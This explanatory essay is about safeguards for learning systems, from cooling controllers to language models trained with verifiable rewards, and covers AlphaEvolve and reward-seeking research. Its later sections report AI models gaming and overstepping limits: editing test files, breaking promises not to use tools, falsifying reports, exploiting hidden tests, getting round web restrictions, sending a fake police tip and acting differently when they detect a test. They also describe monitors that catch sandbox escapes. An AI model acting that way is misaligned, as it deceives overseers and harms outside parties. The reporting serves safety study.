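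In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board, through which doctors regulate their own profession, sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. About three months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a practitioner authorized every request. The state then approved the acne pilot, so the disagreement did not end its use of staged review.

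### Software that keeps changing

Most of these rules assume that software stays the same between tests and fails in ways engineers can list. A learning system can violate both assumptions. The program that controlled cooling in two commercial buildings retrained every day, so a yearly review would come after about 365 versions. ISO/IEC warn that continued learning undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

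Optimization also changes how often a safeguard has to act. In the example with 105,120 decisions a year, the site check let through one unsafe order every 95 years because only 1 order in 10,000 was unsafe. Suppose the learner discovers that warmer water saves energy and runs so close to the limit that 1 order in 100 is unsafe. The check still misses the same share of unsafe orders, but there are now about 1,050 of them a year, so it lets through about one a year.

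Under the example scheme in TR 5469, running the emergency shutdown on separate hardware is not enough to place a daily retrained controller at level D, where learning in use is possible. The scheme's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a controller that keeps pushing a process to its limit does this. Level C allows only learning that takes place before use. The owner also has to restrict the controller's behaviour, for example by keeping its permitted range well inside the shutdown limit, and count how often the shutdown acts.

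A learner may also find a way to satisfy a limit without serving its purpose. If a broker limits each order to 10,000 shares, a program that profits from larger trades can learn to send ten orders in a row. The market access rule partly addresses this, since it covers orders over a short period as well as individual ones, and capital limits apply to the firm's total.

Independent safeguards address many of these problems. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whether the controller is a neural network or a person, and it doesn't need retesting each time the network retrains. Engineers can set simple outer limits like this without understanding the learner, but they do need to understand the harm, measure it directly and leave enough time to act. The controls that Knight lacked would have met those conditions, but a limit on trade size does not prevent collusion.

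### Where stopping is dangerous

An outer limit also needs a safe fallback. Google had its old cooling rules, and Utah's acne patients can see a doctor. A broker can stop sending orders, but this protects the market better than it protects the broker. If Knight had stopped after ten minutes, it would still have owned many unwanted shares. A bank that halts a hedging program halfway through a sharp fall may be left with the risk it was hedging.

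A safe fallback is harder to choose in intensive care, for example when a controller sets the vasopressor dose for a patient in septic shock. If the safeguard stops the drug, the patient's blood pressure may collapse within minutes. If it holds the last dose, it may prolong the error that triggered it. A preset rate works for many insulin pumps because a doctor can choose it in advance for a fairly stable patient, but a patient in shock may need a very different dose an hour later.

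Fixed dose limits are also difficult to set. Suppose patient A is safe on 2 to 6 units and patient B on 8 to 14. A range wide enough for both would let the controller give A more than twice the highest safe dose, or B a quarter of the lowest. To set a narrower range, the safeguard has to estimate what each patient needs, which was supposed to be the learner's task, and it has to do so from the same incomplete chart.

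The remaining fallback is a doctor or nurse, who needs time to arrive, assess the patient and adjust the drug. Suppose the lowest acceptable blood pressure is 65, the pressure is falling by 2 points a minute, and responding takes eight minutes. As with the overheating room, the controller would have to call for help early, in this case at 81. Doctors often keep patients in septic shock not far above 65, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

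## Language models as general optimizers

The controllers described so far take in a fixed list of measurements and put out a fixed list of settings, so they could not use a written note saying that a patient must not have more fluid. A language model takes in text and produces text, so one trained network can solve an equation, repair a program or fill in a web form. Developers now train these models by the same kind of trial and error that earlier teams used on games, and they too have to define what counts as success.

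### Training on checkable tasks

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward comes from the checker at the end. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version has four steps:

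1. The software gives the model a problem $x$ and samples several attempts, $y_1$ to $y_n$.
2. The checker gives each attempt a score $r_i$, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The software subtracts the average score $\bar r$ from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The adjustment follows the direction

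$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, each counts 0 and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it solves some of the time. The attempts also have to differ. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, warns of entropy collapse, in which the model becomes nearly certain of each next token. This can make further training useless or harmful.

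The method is not specific to mathematics. To train on chemistry instead of algebra, a team replaces the problems and the checker and can keep the rest. Many checkable tasks also share the convenient features of games. Software can restart a failed proof without doing any harm, and code that runs in training will usually run the same way in use. These features probably help explain why the method worked so well in mathematics and programming.

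Text also lets developers train one policy across many domains. Earlier policies were limited to one domain because each network's inputs and outputs fitted only its own task, whereas a proof, a program and a command to click a button are all sequences of tokens. A habit a policy learns on coding tasks may then appear when it fills in a form.

### What the checker has to cover

For a language model, the checker serves much of the purpose of a plant's safety specification because it defines success. Each kind of task needs its own checker.

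| Task | Typical checker | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Compares the final answer with a known one | A right answer from faulty reasoning |
| Formal proof | Verifies each step by computer | A valid proof of a statement that its author worded wrongly |
| Programming | Runs a set of tests | Code that works only on those tests |
| Computer use | Inspects the final state of a file or web page | Harm done along the way |
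| Scientific design | Scores the design in a simulator | A design that exploits the simulator's errors |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that the tests accepted, and both models learned to edit the test files. This could have happened even if the tests contained no mistakes, because the specification lacked a rule against changing them.

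Usually, a checker tests only the result, and the sandbox (the closed-off computer on which the model works) enforces such rules. The developer therefore has to write both a checker and sandbox rules for each task, much as the engineers at the two cooling plants wrote a reward and a list of forbidden settings.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model as part of a search that improves a population of programs. The programs accumulate what the system learns about a problem.

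To use AlphaEvolve, the user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a first program, typically a naive one (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The user typically also writes the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs so far and prompts a language model to change them. It compiles and runs the new versions, scores them with the evaluator, and adds the best correct ones to its database.

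AlphaEvolve balances score against variety, for example by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity, because a search that kept only the highest scorer could get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to code for calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it. There the evaluator has to reject a wrong program however fast it runs, so correctness takes priority over the score, as the bitrate limit does in MuZero's video contest.

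One early use of AlphaEvolve was scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. Suppose a server has 10 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory. Two jobs that each need 2 cores and 20 gigabytes would fill the memory and leave 6 cores unusable. One of those jobs and two that each need 4 cores and 10 gigabytes would use the whole server. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that scores how well each server suits a waiting job.

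The evaluator ran each candidate formula in a simulator on records of past workloads. This resembles a trader's backtest but is probably more reliable, because people submit much the same jobs whichever server runs them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen formula also did well on recent workloads that the search had not used. Once deployed, the formula recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaZero's 19 percent in earlier trials is not comparable, because it is a share of the underused hardware only.

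The team preferred this formula to a deep reinforcement learning policy because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. A reviewer can check a few lines of code for a dangerous case, which nobody can do with a large network's weights.

In a smaller result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. An evaluator for this task has to confirm that the new circuit computes the same results as the old one, because a smaller circuit that is occasionally wrong would score well on size. The chip's designers also checked the change. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The result therefore shows that the method can make a valid change to a chip, though the chip would probably have had this improvement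 anyway.

Writing an evaluator can take far longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards so that AlphaEvolve would reach valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only when the experts saw early results. The managers of the two cooling plants had the same difficulty.

The mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog in 2025 how AlphaEvolve exploited a gap in an evaluator. He and his colleagues had asked it for a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners almost on top of one another, which made their distances from any other corner practically the same. Exact arithmetic closes this gap, but someone first has to notice that the high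 score depended on the rounding tolerance.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula also shows that a language model can improve a control system without operating it, since the model finished its work before the formula went into use. A language model that chose each action itself would be too slow to control a plasma that needs new voltages every tenth of a millisecond. It would also be harder to evaluate in advance, as the language-model policies for sepsis were.

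### What carries over from one checker to the next

If a model learns only a trick that exploits one flawed checker, an engineer can fix that checker, for example by protecting the test files, and train again. But a model trained on thousands of checkers might learn a more general strategy of working out what each checker rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking.

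Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that does what its developers want whenever both aims lead to the same action. Asking the model which aim it has is unreliable, and a capable model may recognize a staged conflict as a test. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs by training each one on several thousand invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides, that described what the grader (the automatic checker used in training) rewards and what another party prefers.

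They always made two copies of a model. In one, the documents said that the grader favours feature $f$ and the developer favours its opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy's work has the feature, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader } f,\ \text{developer not } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader not } f,\ \text{developer } f)$$

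where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe what both the grader and the users want. In early trials they described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the other wanted the same thing. A model that switched to the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

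The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. The features were harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to documents in general.

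In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and was then given a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
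|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore had little effect, but telling it that the grader rewards honesty had a large one. Training may have already taught the model to expect a reward for finishing. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

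The two Redwood models give some independent support. Højmark and colleagues used one of the style features to compare each model before and after training on the exploitable tests. The average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned more than how to do that.

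The evidence for a rising trend comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was clear in two of the team's four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. Released models also go through safety training, which this run left out, so the 87 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a released model would break a promise.

### More varied training

Training a language model in more varied environments may not make it safer, as it usually does for a policy that controls an industrial plant. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because that strategy scores well in many environments. If they are right, spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments could favour this strategy over tricks that work in only a few.

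Training a model in more environments gives a trick that works in only one of them fewer chances to earn a reward. If 10,000 training attempts are spread over 10 environments, the trick has about 1,000 chances. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it has about 10. A strategy that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases.

Doing the task as the developers intended also earns reward in almost every environment, so training on varied environments favours that as well as reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different rewards only where a checker is flawed. If 10 of the 1,000 checkers reward something unintended, a perfect reward-seeker passes all 1,000, while a model that does what the developers meant passes 990. The difference is small, but it always favours the reward-seeker, since no environment rewards the intended behaviour more. Adding environments therefore helps only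 if their checkers are better. Højmark and colleagues similarly say that broader training may fail to remove reward-seeking.

The o3 results compare earlier and later versions from one training run, so they do not test this argument. A direct test would hold the amount of training fixed and vary the number of environments.

### Cheating close to release

Developers can repair checkers, watch for cheating and train against it, but a model may still cheat shortly before its release. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

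Models therefore differ in how often they are caught, but the comparison does not show why. Their developers may have trained them differently, or one model may be better at finding exploits.

Counting how often models cheat on tests is difficult. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test tasks using information they were not supposed to have, for example by looking up the published fix for a programming bug. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but the agency warns that its software may have missed others. A model whose cheating is harder to detect would appear to cheat less in any such count. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, urges evaluators to search for cheating proactively.

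### Tests on other people's websites

A coding task run in a sandbox can be as harmless as a game of chess, but a computer-use test run on the live internet can affect websites that belong to other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

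In one case, a model sent an invented tip to a police department. The test environment had no way to retract it, and whoever receives such a tip may not know it came from a test.

Anthropic calls the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier that year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and did not say how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred. The report therefore shows that the assumption of a harmless test failed, but not how often.

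The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such actions. It said the software had blocked every case in the report. That result is a useful check on known failures, but it is weaker evidence that the software would catch workarounds nobody has seen yet.

Rijo reports that Anthropic is also reviewing the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. An unintended action matters more in training than in a test, because training reinforces a workaround that helps the model pass, making it more likely on the next attempt. The number of attempts matters too. If one in 100,000 attempts affected somebody else's system, a million would produce about ten such cases.

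Better isolation would prevent effects outside the test environment without changing what the model tries to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also found faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

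### Limits that a model can read

A language model differs from a plant controller in how engineers can change its limits. If a chiller is out for repair and the water must stay below 46 degrees, engineers have to change the code that screens the learned controller's orders, whereas they can tell a language model the new limit. The screening code can block only the actions that its designers described, but a language model can apply a general rule, such as "do not submit forms to real organizations", to a website that no one put on a list.

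A language model may even identify a limit that the designers forgot. The robot that learned to push against a wheelchair had no information about what happens to a real wheelchair when something pushes it. A language model's training data includes text about wheelchairs, so an engineer could ask it what might go wrong before the robot's training starts.

A model that understands a limit may still break it. In one recorded run, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to broken promises, reasoned about how the grader would score the task, promised not to use a tool and then used it. Masking the tool, so that the model could not select it, would have prevented this regardless of what the model had learned about its grader.

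Language models also weaken the assumption that a system will behave in use as it did in release tests. A cooling controller has no input indicating whether it is being inspected, so its behaviour in a test is fair evidence of how it will later behave under the same conditions. A language model can often infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was given a choice between writing code in the grader's preferred style and in the user's. It identified the choice as a test and used the user's style because it expected the graders to reward that.
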